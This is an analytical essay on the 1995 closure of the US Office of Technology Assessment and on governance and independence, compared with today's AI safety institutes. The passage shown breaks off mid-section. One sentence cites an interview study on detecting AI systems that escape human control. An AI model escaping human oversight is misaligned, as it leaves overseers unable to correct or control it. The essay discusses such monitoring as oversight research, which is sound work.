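# Why government technology assessment offices close or survive, and what that means for AI safety institutes

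## Technology assessment offices and AI safety institutes: what they do and whom they serve

A technology assessment office is a public body that studies the likely effects of new technologies for lawmakers. The US Congress created the best-known one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972, and a number of European parliaments followed in the 1980s and 1990s. OTA lost its funding in 1995 and closed, while most of its European counterparts still operate. Since 2023, several governments have founded AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. Because the institutes are only a few years old, the half-century history of technology assessment offices, including some closures, is the closest available record of what helps a small expert body survive within a state. How much of that history applies to the institutes depends on how similar the two kinds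 of body are, and they are quite different in some respects.

### Technology assessment and foresight

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects and the available policy options, done to inform decision-makers. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research department, notes in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) that the term has no single authoritative definition, so it relies on the law that created OTA.

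*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. OTA was to identify impacts and, where possible, trace cause and effect. It was also to look for other technical methods of carrying out a programme, and for other programmes that would reach the same goal, and to compare the effects of all these. It was then to present the results to the responsible committees and point out where more research was necessary. This list of duties gives as much space to comparing alternatives as to identifying dangers, but it does not include choosing among the alternatives. According to Peter Blair's history of the office, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, OTA's architects wanted reports that would inform a debate without recommending a particular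 policy.

European offices adopted the idea and widened it. Hennen and Nierling's *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* describes two impulses behind technology assessment, towards expert analysis and towards public deliberation. Expert analysis dominated at OTA, but the impulse towards public deliberation strongly influenced the founding of the European institutes, many of which set out to inform and stir public debate as well as brief members of parliament. Their subjects are often quite specific. Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, has an Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), whose *Assessing the impact of technology* (2025) lists cybersecurity in the food sector and the military use of quantum technologies among its recent subjects.

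Foresight is systematic work on developments not yet on the political agenda. An EU report, *Mutual learning exercise Foresight State of Play*, defines it as "the disciplined analysis of alternative futures" and adds that it should inform present decisions and draw on people beyond the usual experts. Much of it is horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change. For *Horizon scan 2024*, the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) asked hundreds of experts what parliament might have to deal with in the next five years and identified more than 100 issues. The German office, TAB, has had horizon scans done since 2014 and, in *Horizon scanning*, counts them among the methods of technology assessment.

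So the distinction between the two is loose, and the phrase "early indications" would cover both. But Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, concludes that in practice OTA became an information agency that answered requests from Congress and did little independent early warning. He attributes this to how the office came about.

### Why Congress wanted an office of its own

In the early 1960s the federal research budget was growing fast, President Kennedy had promised a moon landing, and Congress had to vote on programmes that few of its members could judge. George Miller, chairman of the House science committee, complained in 1963 that members had to "take a great deal on faith". That August Senator Edward Bartlett introduced a bill for a congressional science office, saying that committees got their expert advice from the people who had designed a programme and stood to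 spend its budget. The bill never reached the floor. A House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened hearings in October, but its 1964 staff study recommended making better use of existing sources, such as the National Academy of Sciences, rather than creating a new agency.

Daddario was also interested in the damage that technology was doing to the environment. Kunkle writes that this interest led to the concept of technology assessment, which the subcommittee announced in 1966. Hennen and Nierling date the term's entry into politics to 1967, when Daddario introduced a first bill. The bill to create an office followed in April 1970. Opponents saw technology assessment as regulation in disguise. The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even past ones, and that a fee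 on polluters would work better. Critics in industry spoke of "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that he had no intention of regulating anything, and from then on he and his allies talked mostly about the information Congress would gain and its independence from the executive.

The House debated the bill in February 1972. Charles Mosher, a Republican from Ohio, told his colleagues that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Some members feared for their own powers, and the bill's managers assured them that the office would not take over any of Congress's functions. Others asked whether the Congressional Research Service or Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), could do the work more cheaply. President Nixon signed the act in October. Blair counts the act among several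 steps Congress took to reassert itself against Nixon's presidency, along with creating the Congressional Budget Office.

Kunkle holds that Congress created the office more to get advice independent of the executive than out of environmental concern. The order of events supports his view, since the complaints of 1963 came before anyone in Congress spoke of technology assessment. But independence was also the easier motive to defend in public once industry had objected to the environmental one. Either way, the members who had asked for a counterweight to the executive did not want the new office to act on its own, and they kept it under close control.

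### Three ways to organise an office

OTA was an agency inside the legislature, under a governing board of six senators and six representatives drawn equally from the two parties. European parliaments treated it as a model but built rather different things. Hennen and Nierling sort them into three forms:

- a committee of legislators that writes reports itself, as in the French parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological options (OPECST);
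- an office inside parliament or under contract to it, as in Germany, where a research institute in Karlsruhe has run the office for the Bundestag since 1990;
- an independent institute with a public task and parliament as its main client, as with the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands.

The forms differ in how much of the work politicians do and how closely the office is tied to them. A committee can hardly lose touch with parliament, because it is made up of members of parliament. An independent institute can speak to the public in its own name, but it has to keep winning the attention of legislators who may never have met its staff.

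Most of these bodies belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network. Lord Kennet, who chaired the British office's advisory board, proposed the network. According to *Cross-European Technology Assessment*, the British, French, German, Dutch, Danish and European Parliament offices founded it in 1990. It has a council and a presidency that rotates every year, but it does not direct its members. Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a full member must operate in Europe, work on technology assessment or something close to it, serve a parliament, have its own budget and secretariat, and be competent in scientific and technical questions. In November 2026 EPTA said it had 23 members, although its *Full Members* lists 14 full members and 10 associates. GAO is an associate, as is the Danish Board of Technology, a founding member that is now a private foundation. An AI safety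 institute that reports to a minister could not join as a full member, because it does not serve a parliament.

### Authorisation and appropriation

OTA has been closed for three decades but still exists in law, because Congress creates an agency in one step and pays for it in another. GAO's *Federal Budget* (2025) defines an authorisation as legislation that establishes a federal agency or programme and keeps it going, either indefinitely or for a set period. An appropriation, which OTA needed every year, is the authority to commit money and pay it out of the Treasury for specified purposes.

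An authorisation of appropriations permits Congress to vote money later but, unlike an appropriation, provides none itself. The 1972 act authorised up to $5 million for OTA's first two fiscal years together and "such sums as may be necessary" after that, which could be zero. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress voted $2 million for fiscal year 1974, a peak of $21.3 million for 1995, and $3.6 million for 1996 to close the office.

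Congress never repealed the act, and the sentence that creates OTA was still in force in the 2026 U.S. Code (*Title 2, §472*). To revive the office, Congress would have to fund it and appoint a new governing board and advisory council. It would not need to pass a new founding law because, according to GAO, a statute that gives an agency its functions is sufficient authority for later appropriations.

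A statutory basis, meaning an act of the legislature that establishes an office and sets its tasks, protects the office against some threats but not others. A president cannot abolish by decree an office that Congress has written into law, but Congress can stop funding it without changing the law. The British AI institute has worked under the reverse arrangement, with funding but no statute of its own.

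### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026, and the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

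AI safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. It renamed the taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the same month the United States announced its own institute. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical bodies within government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their core work was safety evaluations, in which staff test a model on a range of tasks to learn what it can do in dangerous fields such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Their work on research, standards and international cooperation developed around these evaluations.

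It is not always clear which bodies count as AI safety institutes. The EU's AI Office runs evaluations too, but it also regulates the whole European market, and a Chinese network with a similar name had little visible government involvement. The institutes also varied widely in size. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one began with $10 million and about a dozen staff. In its last full year, OTA had twice the American institute's starting budget and a ceiling of 143 employees.

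Technology assessment offices and AI safety institutes both bring technical knowledge to people in power who lack it, but they serve different people. OTA's act placed it "within and responsible to the legislative branch" and gave the minority party half the seats on its governing board, so the opposition had a stake in it. An AI safety institute works for the government of the day. In Britain, Parliament sees what ministers choose to pass on. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when a leading developer refuses the British institute early access to a model, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public.

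A technology assessment office can be housed or funded by one institution and serve another. The German office sits in a research institute and serves the Bundestag, and for decades the Danish research ministry paid for a board that advised the Danish parliament. The executive houses and funds the AI safety institutes and also uses their results, so they have only one patron, while a parliamentary office has several parties to please and can turn to them for support.

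Their products differ even more. Congress forbade OTA to operate "any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities". Its job was to gather what others knew and turn it into options for legislators. An AI safety institute's main work is testing. The British institute, for example, has reported that the most advanced models can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of a professional with more than ten years' experience. A technology assessment might start from that finding and examine who would gain or lose from it and what a legislature could do. The test result does not answer those questions, and it starts to go out of date as soon as a stronger model appears. But it is new information, which OTA seldom had to offer. That may help the institutes answer the charge that they duplicate others' work. Opponents made that charge against OTA before it opened, and Araujo and colleagues report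 that some analysts have already made it against the institutes.

To run its tests, an institute needs something that belongs to a private company. OTA had stronger formal powers to get what it needed. Executive agencies had to give it the information it requested, and a majority of its governing board could subpoena witnesses and documents. As of early 2026, the British institute could not compel a developer to disclose anything, demand changes to a model or block its release, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about how to detect AI systems that escape human control. They concluded that companies hold many of the most telling traces, for instance in internal logs, and they want the safety institutes to act as a bridge to such closed data. This would work only as long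 as the companies agreed to it. Bartlett objected in 1963 that the legislature took its advice from those with money at stake. A similar objection applies here, because the government depends for its evidence on the firms whose products it is examining.

Legal form varies among the assessment offices as well as between them and the institutes:

| Body | Founded | Client | Legal basis | Status in late 2026 |
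|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | 1972 | US Congress | Act of Congress, still in force | No funding since February 1996 |
| GAO's technology assessment team | 2019 | US Congress | Instruction from Congress to an existing agency | Operating |
| German office | 1990 | Bundestag | Contract between the Bundestag and a research institute | Operating |
| Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | Danish parliament and public; since 2012 also other policymakers | Acts of parliament until 2012, then a private foundation | Operating without its former public status |
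| UK AI institute | 2023 | UK government | Government decision | Operating as the AI Security Institute |
| US centre | 2023 | US government | Executive decision | Operating under its third name |

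## How Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995

In November 1994 the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress. Their election programme, the Contract with America, promised smaller government, and the new leaders meant to begin with Congress itself. Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who now chaired the subcommittee that drafts the Senate's version of Congress's own budget, let it be known early in 1995 that he intended to end OTA's funding. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) followed the affair in its policy newsletter. According to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995), the leaders wanted to take $200 million out of a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. OTA's share of that budget was about $22 million, a little under 1 per cent. (Congress later took back $0.7 million, which leaves the $21.3 million usually given for that year.)

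OTA had produced some 750 publications by then, counting background papers and workshop proceedings. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of the office, puts its output in its mature years at twenty to thirty reports a year, and the cost of each project at around half a million dollars. Its staff size is less certain, since AIP gave a figure of 190 for 1995, well above the legal limit of 143. The Congressional Research Service thinks OTA may have begun counting contractors in its staffing figures in 1992, which would explain the gap.

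The new House leadership never formally appointed its half of OTA's governing board. By March, Robert Walker, the Republican chair of the House science committee, was telling reporters that OTA was "in real trouble" with the members who controlled its funding.

### A vote annulled and repeated

The House Appropriations Committee presented its bill for Congress's own 1996 budget on 15 June. The bill cut spending by $155 million, or 8.2 per cent, and removed 2,350 jobs. It contained no money for OTA, which was enough to close the office without repealing the 1972 act. Ron Packard of California, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, listed OTA's elimination among the bill's savings, along with the barber shop's fund, a warehouse and a car park.

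The bill reached the floor on 21 June, and the debate is transcribed in the Congressional Record (1995). Vic Fazio, a California Democrat who had chaired the subcommittee until that year, proposed giving OTA $18.62 million, 15 per cent less than before. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who headed OTA's governing board, then offered a cheaper substitute. He proposed adding $15 million to the budget of the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, and taking about $16.6 million from the rest of the Library.

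Houghton's text did not mention OTA, but members on both sides understood it as a transfer of OTA's work and most of its staff. Henry Hyde, a Republican from Illinois, told the House that 50 of 190 jobs would be cut and the function would remain. Fazio, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record, said the plan would "essentially abolish OTA" as an agency while keeping its core staff together.

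After about twenty minutes of debate, the House voted 228 to 201 to make Houghton's version, rather than Fazio's, the text it would vote on. Within the hour, it rejected the amended proposal, 213 to 214.

David Bonior, the Democratic whip, protested at once that the chair had closed the vote while two Democrats, Earl Hilliard of Alabama and Thomas Foglietta of Pennsylvania, were standing at the front of the chamber with their voting cards out. The chair denied this. Hilliard and Foglietta had both voted for Houghton's version, and both voted for the transfer when they got another chance. With their votes, the transfer would have passed by 215 to 214. The House adjourned in the middle of the afternoon, and the next morning Democrats accused the Republicans of hurrying to get to a fundraising event in New York (Congressional Record, 1995).

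Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, maintained that the vote had been proper but conceded that many members, especially Republicans who had supported Houghton, felt they had been robbed of victory. As AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports, House leaders agreed to annul the result and hold the vote again. Before the new vote, Packard told members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the amendment. The House passed the amendment anyway, 220 to 204.

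On 22 June 1995 the House passed the amendment to transfer funds and staff, although the Congressional Research Service's history of OTA states that it "was not passed". The Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) lists how each member voted and includes the chair's announcement that the amendment was agreed to. The Research Service's history also quotes the Senate Appropriations Committee, which wrote that the House had adopted the transfer. The claim that it was not passed may be based on the annulled vote of the day before, or it may mean only that the transfer never became law.

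### The Senate and the conference

The Senate Appropriations Committee took up its own version of the bill in the week of 17 July and voted to end OTA. It also rejected the House's plan to transfer OTA to the Congressional Research Service, arguing that the two differed in purpose, method and governance and that merging them would substantially harm the Research Service.

On the Senate floor on 20 July, Ernest Hollings, a Democrat from South Carolina, proposed a different way to save OTA. His amendment would have given OTA $15 million and required the Librarian of Congress to plan a merger of OTA, GAO and the Government Printing Office into a single Office of Congressional Services by 2002. Two of his five co-sponsors were Republicans, Orrin Hatch of Utah and Ted Stevens of Alaska. The Senate, with the support of majority leader Bob Dole, voted 54 to 45 to set the amendment aside.

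Because the two chambers had passed different bills, a conference committee of members from both had to write a common text, which each chamber could then only accept or reject as a whole. AIP judged in *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) that neither was likely to reject a $2.2 billion bill over a $15 million item. The procedure also meant that people who disagreed with the House's position represented it in the negotiations. Packard led for the House on the bill, and after losing in June he had promised to "fight to shut it down in conference". Mack, his Senate counterpart, had sought the same result since the winter.

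By the end of July, the conferees had agreed to close the office. The Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), a lobby for research funding, reported in *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) that they had sided with Harry Reid, a Democratic senator from Nevada, who considered OTA "a luxury". The conferees took back almost all of the $15 million that the House had added for the Congressional Research Service and restored the Library of Congress's budget.

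Congress gave OTA $3.6 million for an orderly shutdown. In the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 1854, Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), Packard mentions both this sum and $6.1 million. The larger figure probably includes the $2.5 million that the same bill provided for a new Office of Compliance, since that is exactly the difference between the two.

When the House debated the bill's final text on 6 September, David Obey, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, warned that President Clinton would veto it if it reached him before the other spending bills. The dispute was about timing and did not involve OTA. Houghton (1995) placed a farewell, *In Memoriam*, in the Congressional Record, thanking more than 200 people and giving 29 September as OTA's closing date.

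### Duplication and delay

Packard mainly argued that other agencies already did OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service had a science division, he said, and GAO had scientific staff. Congress could also turn to the National Academy of Sciences or hire contractors. Opponents had been saying this since before OTA opened. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who held the chair Mack would hold in 1995, said his colleagues' recurring questions about duplication made him doubt the need for the office. Congress kept it, and its budget continued to grow.

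The argument has some merit, since all these bodies wrote reports on science for Congress, but they wrote different kinds. OTA specialised in laying out the options and their drawbacks. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out in 2006 that many members want this so that they can decide for themselves, whereas the National Academies generally bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do.

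Packard's own bill is a better test of how much duplication mattered. He expected the Research Service and GAO to take over whatever was essential, but he froze the Research Service's budget and cut GAO's by 15 per cent, with more cuts to follow. David Skaggs, a Democrat from Colorado, objected that neither had room for extra work. Houghton then proposed merging OTA into the Research Service at about two-thirds of the cost, which should have satisfied a critic of duplication. Packard opposed that too, preferring that the Research Service absorb the work without extra money. He now said that the Library would lose 306 posts and a quarter of its cataloguing. Fazio answered that the committee had left $26 million of its spending allowance unused, more than enough to repay the Library.

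The House subcommittee justified closing OTA by saying that it did much the same thing as the Congressional Research Service. The Senate committee refused to merge the two because they were so different. Congress closed OTA without resolving this disagreement, which suggests that duplication was more a respectable reason for the closure than the deciding one.

The complaint that OTA was slow had more substance. Walker credited OTA with decent work on long-term questions but criticised how long its reports took. In 2001 he wrote that too many had appeared well after Congress had made its decision. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that a report could take 18 months or more. House members serve two-year terms, so a study that a committee requested in the first spring of a term might not arrive until the next election was near.

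Some of OTA's work was quicker. In September 1994, Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican on OTA's governing board, asked the office what it would cost telephone companies to keep their new networks open to lawful wiretaps. By June 1995 he had preliminary results and expected the final report within weeks. OTA also briefed committees, testified and wrote short memoranda while its long studies were under way.

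Much of the delay arose because OTA consulted many outsiders and put its work through rigorous peer review. These practices were also its main protection against accusations of bias, so it could not have worked much faster without some risk. OTA had been slow for years by 1995 and was trying to improve. Its slowness may have made members less willing to fight for the office, but it can hardly explain why Congress closed it that year.

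### Bias

Conservatives had distrusted OTA since the 1970s, and its critical reports on President Reagan's missile-defence programme in the 1980s deepened that distrust. According to *Science and Congress*, Republican resentment over those reports later hurt the office. Former Speaker Newt Gingrich also distrusted OTA and thought its advice was inadequate and often bad. Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview with former OTA assistant director Peter Blair, quotes Gingrich as calling the office "a staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats".

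Little of this came up when the House debated the amendments. Packard, the only member who spoke against OTA in that exchange, did not accuse it of bias. He praised its "good, solid professionals" and said it had done a good job. Most of the members who spoke for OTA were Republicans. On 22 June, nearly all the Democrats and about thirty Republicans voted for the transfer, although the Republican Speaker had said he opposed it. In the Senate, Hatch put his name to the Hollings amendment, although he had quarrelled bitterly with an OTA director in the late 1970s.

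Silence about bias in the debate is weak evidence about motives. A leader who thinks an office is full of opponents may well find it easier to talk about duplication, particularly when he needs the votes of colleagues who like the office. Gingrich openly wanted the amendment to fail, and he gave a reason in later remarks. Suspicion of bias most likely mattered a good deal to some of the leaders and much less to the party's ordinary members, who split over the amendment.

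Two of OTA's senior people gave different accounts of how much politics mattered. Jack Gibbons, who became director in 1979 and led the office through its most respected years, warned in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies repeatedly proved "inconvenient to vested political interests". He was speaking of the future, but his warning implies that something similar had happened before. When the interviewer put the remark to Blair, he doubted that it was true of 1995, because members of the two parties were still writing laws together in committee then, but he agreed that it would be true now. He did not think the missile-defence reports were the most significant factor.

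Neither man is a neutral witness. Gibbons attributes the closure to OTA's honesty, while Blair partly blames the office for being slow and having too few allies. An insider has less reason to invent Blair's account, which also fits the votes better.

Gingrich also had a criticism unrelated to party. He said members of Congress had many ways to get scientific advice directly from scientists and did not need to get it from staff. If he was right, a fairer or faster OTA would have been just as unnecessary. Blair replies that Congress gets plenty of advice but has no one to judge it. When a congressman raised the same point at a 2005 hearing, Blair told him he needed the equivalent of a house inspector, someone independent who could check the quality of what others were telling him.

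Gingrich's argument is strongest when scientists agree and a member of Congress knows whom to ask. It is weaker when experts contradict each other or have a stake in the outcome, as was the case when Congress created the office.

### A whole agency for 1 per cent

Blair attributes the closure less to OTA's work than to how abolishing it would look. GAO lost far more people in those years, but even deep cuts left it in existence. Closing OTA, which accounted for 1 per cent of the legislative budget, let the Republicans say they had abolished an entire agency.

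Packard told the House that the legislative budget bill amounted to 0.12 per cent of federal spending but was important "in a symbolic sense", because Congress would be applying to itself the cuts it meant to apply to everyone else. If the whole government cut its budget in the same proportion, he said, the deficit would fall by $133 billion in a year. By the end of the debate he was calling the vote on OTA a test of whether members were serious about reducing their own agencies. This argument also appealed to some Democrats. Tim Roemer of Indiana, who had never voted for a legislative budget in his four years in the House, voted for this one because he thought Congress should take the first step.

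Saving money was partly a real reason for closing OTA. The final bill was $205.7 million below the previous year's, slightly more than the $200 million cut the leaders wanted. If the bill had given OTA $15 million instead of the money to close it, and nothing else had changed, the cut would have been about $194 million. The leaders could have found the difference elsewhere. In the same year they cut $75 million from GAO, more than three times OTA's whole budget. But OTA was the simplest thing to remove because it had a single line in the bill, provided that nobody powerful objected.

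### Who was prepared to defend it

In February 1995 *Congressional Quarterly*, in a passage that AIP reprinted, predicted that OTA would close because it had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill". Blair gives a similar explanation in hindsight. OTA took its requests from committee chairs, and committee staff read its reports closely, but other members seldom dealt with it. By his estimate, the 1994 election replaced a third of the members, and the newcomers did not know what OTA was or why they should care.

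The names in the Record partly support his account. Most of the members who defended OTA in June had worked with it. Houghton, Oxley and George Brown of California sat on its board. Hyde and William Clinger chaired full committees, Constance Morella chaired a subcommittee, and John Dingell had run the House energy and commerce committee for many years. Only three of the thirty or so Republicans who voted for the transfer had entered the House that January, in a new Republican class of more than seventy. But those newcomers were also the party's keenest budget-cutters, so their votes do not show whether they opposed OTA because they did not know it or because they had come to Washington to cut spending.

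The members who led the attack certainly did not act out of ignorance. Packard had sat for years on the science committee, and he praised OTA's "invaluable service" while arguing for its abolition. Walker knew the office well and chaired the committee with the most obvious use for it, yet he voted against the transfer all three times. Blair's account therefore explains why OTA had too few defenders better than why anyone attacked it. The attack came from leaders who wanted a visible cut, some of whom also disliked the office.

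OTA's rules for requesting studies made it more vulnerable. A committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee, but an ordinary member could not. This kept the workload manageable and the requests serious, and it gave OTA very influential patrons as long as the same people ran the committees. Many of them lost their chairs on the same day in January 1995. Fazio admitted during the debate that Congress had not always used OTA as much as it should have.

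The public did not help OTA either. After the Senate vote, AIP told its readers that OTA's best hope was for constituents to write to their members, and that the item could be dropped without significant public support. Most people had probably never heard of the office. Anyone could get its reports, but it wrote them for congressional committees.

### How close the vote was

The votes in Congress make it doubtful that OTA's closure was inevitable, even with a new majority determined to cut Congress and few members who used the office. A majority of the House voted to keep OTA's work going, although the leadership controlled the agenda and the Speaker had made his opposition known. In the Senate, the Hollings amendment would have escaped defeat if five members had changed sides. AIP had written in June that Senate support would put OTA in a much stronger position in the conference, since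 conferees traditionally look for middle ground. The House voted for $15 million and the Senate for no funding, and the conferees adopted the Senate's position.

Support for OTA was also weaker than the first vote suggested. More than twenty of the 228 members who preferred Houghton's version to Fazio's, nearly all of them Republicans, voted against the amended proposal within the hour. They presumably wanted no plan at all, but preferred the cheaper one if there had to be one. The vote of 22 June, by 220 to 204, is the better measure of support. It shows a narrow majority, and many of its members did not think OTA was worth a fight over the whole bill in September.

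OTA's opponents also had the easier task, because they needed to win only once, while its supporters had to win in both chambers and again in the conference every year. The same was true in the previous twenty years, but in 1995 the people who drafted the budget in both chambers wanted to close OTA.

Even a victory would not have preserved the office as it was. A few days after the House vote, Lee Hamilton, a Democrat from Indiana, told his constituents that the bill would leave OTA "downsized" (Hamilton (1995), in *Congressional Reform*). But the House had voted for a unit inside the Congressional Research Service with about a quarter fewer staff, and the text did not mention a separate board. Such a unit might have gained the wider range of users that OTA lacked, since the Research Service answers questions from every member. Hollings's plan would have kept OTA operating under its own name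 only until the merger. Only Fazio's original amendment would have kept OTA a separate agency, and the House never voted on it because Houghton's text replaced it.

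## Who controls the topics and the findings

OTA's governing board, which Houghton's plan left out, gave the two parties joint control of the office's work. The independence of such an office depends on who appoints its head, chooses its topics, approves its reports and publishes them. Different people can hold these powers. For example, a legislature can choose every topic without interfering in the findings, or let the staff choose what to study but withhold the results from the public.

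### OTA's governing board

Congress nearly gave the president much of this control. Under the bill that reached the House floor in 1972, the board would have had four members of Congress, four public members chosen by the president, the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and OTA's director. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, reckoned that this gave the president a seven-to-four majority. According to Kunkle, the House adopted Brooks's amendment, which limited the board to legislators and gave the majority party three-fifths of the seats. The equal split between the parties came later, as a compromise with the Senate.

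OTA's board, whose chair alternated between the House and the Senate, appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him early. The director sat on the board but had no vote. Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board could propose a full assessment, and the board had to approve every one. According to The New Atlantis, when a committee chair requested an assessment, OTA also wanted the committee's senior minority member to agree.

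In practice the staff had more say than these rules suggest. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, found that board meetings averaged less than an hour and that the board usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation. Members' aides had settled any disagreements beforehand. OTA's staff also suggested subjects to committees, which then formally requested them.

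For each major assessment, OTA convened a panel of 12 to 20 outsiders from industry, labour, consumer groups and research. Up to 100 people might review the draft. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, but before the board approved the final text, it received a memo listing the main criticisms and OTA's answers. The 1972 act allowed OTA to publish its findings unless this would break national security law or the board chose to withhold them under freedom-of-information exemptions. The power to publish is separate from the power to approve, and it has become topical again since the US centre halted publication of its AI tests.

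All this applied only to full assessments. Warner writes that any member of Congress could ask for a shorter background paper. The director could spend up to $30,000 on one without the board's consent, and OTA could publish it without the board's approval.

### Neutrality as a survival strategy

OTA's board had equal numbers from each party, but this did not make the office neutral at first. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in The New Atlantis, writes that in the early years several board members "were able to place their own staff at the agency". In 1977 Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, left the board, complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, dominated the office. Newspapers reported that Kennedy had forced out the first director, Emilio Daddario, to make room for an aide, which Daddario denied.

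His successor, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took control of hiring away from the members. Individual members had been able to use their own people on the staff to get around the balance of votes on the board. When a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget over the hiring change, Peterson recalls replying that he would "rather have half the budget and a credible organization".

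OTA also avoided telling Congress what to do. Blair told Statecraft that only the first assessment made recommendations, and that OTA came to see making them as a mistake. A 1993 study of the drug industry, for example, took no side in the argument over high prices. Avoiding recommendations did not keep OTA from publishing awkward facts, and the same study reported that federal laboratories had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in developing drugs. Some members disliked the approach, and one leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" rather than a list of options.

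Bimber (1996), in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, explains this caution by the structure of Congress. He argues that experts' neutrality depends on whom they serve, rather than on how close they are to politics, as is commonly thought. Experts who serve a single master can gain by showing loyalty. OTA served two chambers, two parties and dozens of committees, and the minority party might later control its budget. Taking a side would have pleased some of them but given others a reason to cut its funding. OTA therefore stayed neutral to survive, whatever its staff privately believed.

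The theory fits OTA's later years better than its early ones. The office had just as many masters in 1974, and so the same incentive to be careful, yet it drifted towards one powerful senator and became careful only after the scandal of 1977 had put its future in doubt. An AI safety institute has much less of this incentive because it has a single patron.

### Peterson's priorities list

Peterson also wanted to change how OTA chose its topics. The 1972 act had provided for an advisory council made up mostly of outside experts, but the board began ignoring it almost immediately. In February 1974 Kennedy proposed a study of generic drugs to settle a dispute in his own health subcommittee, and the board went ahead rather than wait a month for the council to meet. Harold Brown, the council's chairman, resigned in 1975 because the council had only a marginal role. Most topics came from committees,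 which asked about matters already in front of them.

In 1978 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) asked several thousand people and organisations which technological issues mattered most. The newsletter article *OTA Develops Priority List to Guide Assessment Activity* (1978) reports that suggestions from staff and published work brought the total to 4,293. Staff reduced these to 286 and then to a short list. The selection criteria, set out in OTA's annual report for 1978, included congressional interest and whether a study would provide foresight. The final list, in *"OTA Priorities 1979" Delivered to Congress* (1979), ranked 30 topics. National water supply came first, and the list also included world population, the effects of microprocessors on society and the technology of peace.

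Blair says the committee chairs on the board thought the list undermined their ability to get the studies they wanted. OTA could not afford both sets of studies, and Blair calls Peterson's initiative "perhaps an overreach". Senator Orrin Hatch objected instead to the proposed study of population, because it discussed contraception. By Peterson's account, Hatch then accused him of ethical lapses and waste. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after little more than a year, to "remove this source of antagonism". He also had a job waiting that he had long wanted, as president of the Audubon Society, a conservation group.

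OTA's newsletters from the time give a more favourable account. Kennedy called the list "the most important work OTA has done to date", and the board's Republican vice-chairman, Larry Winn, welcomed it as a milestone. In October 1978 the board approved six projects from the draft list and only one that a committee had requested. These approvals are stronger evidence than the praise, because Peterson's own staff wrote the newsletters and were unlikely to print complaints. The board's members may have welcomed a list to choose from but liked it less when it began to compete with their own requests.

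His successor, Jack Gibbons, moved OTA back towards the committees. In OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1979* (1980), Senator Ted Stevens, by then the board's vice-chairman, described a "tumultuous year" that included a budget crisis. The board gave Gibbons more freedom to develop proposals and answer urgent requests, but made sure it got the information it needed to oversee him. Gibbons surveyed the committees every year about their needs and asked the advisory council to help him anticipate them.

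OTA could still study problems early under this arrangement, but it needed a committee willing to request the work. Blair gives the example of a 1980s study of whether the electricity system would break down if Congress deregulated it. OTA began preparing early because it saw that the industry was in turmoil, and it found that deregulation was technically possible if done carefully. John Dingell, whose committee was under pressure from the utilities, was grateful for the answer. Nobody in Congress had a comparable reason to request a study of world population.

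### The missile-defence reports

One of the six projects approved from Peterson's list was a study of the effects of nuclear war. It went to a new military group under Peter Sharfman, which later took on missile defence, OTA's most controversial subject. In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles. Sharfman's group expected Congress to ask about it and commissioned a physicist, Ashton Carter, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could stop the missiles.

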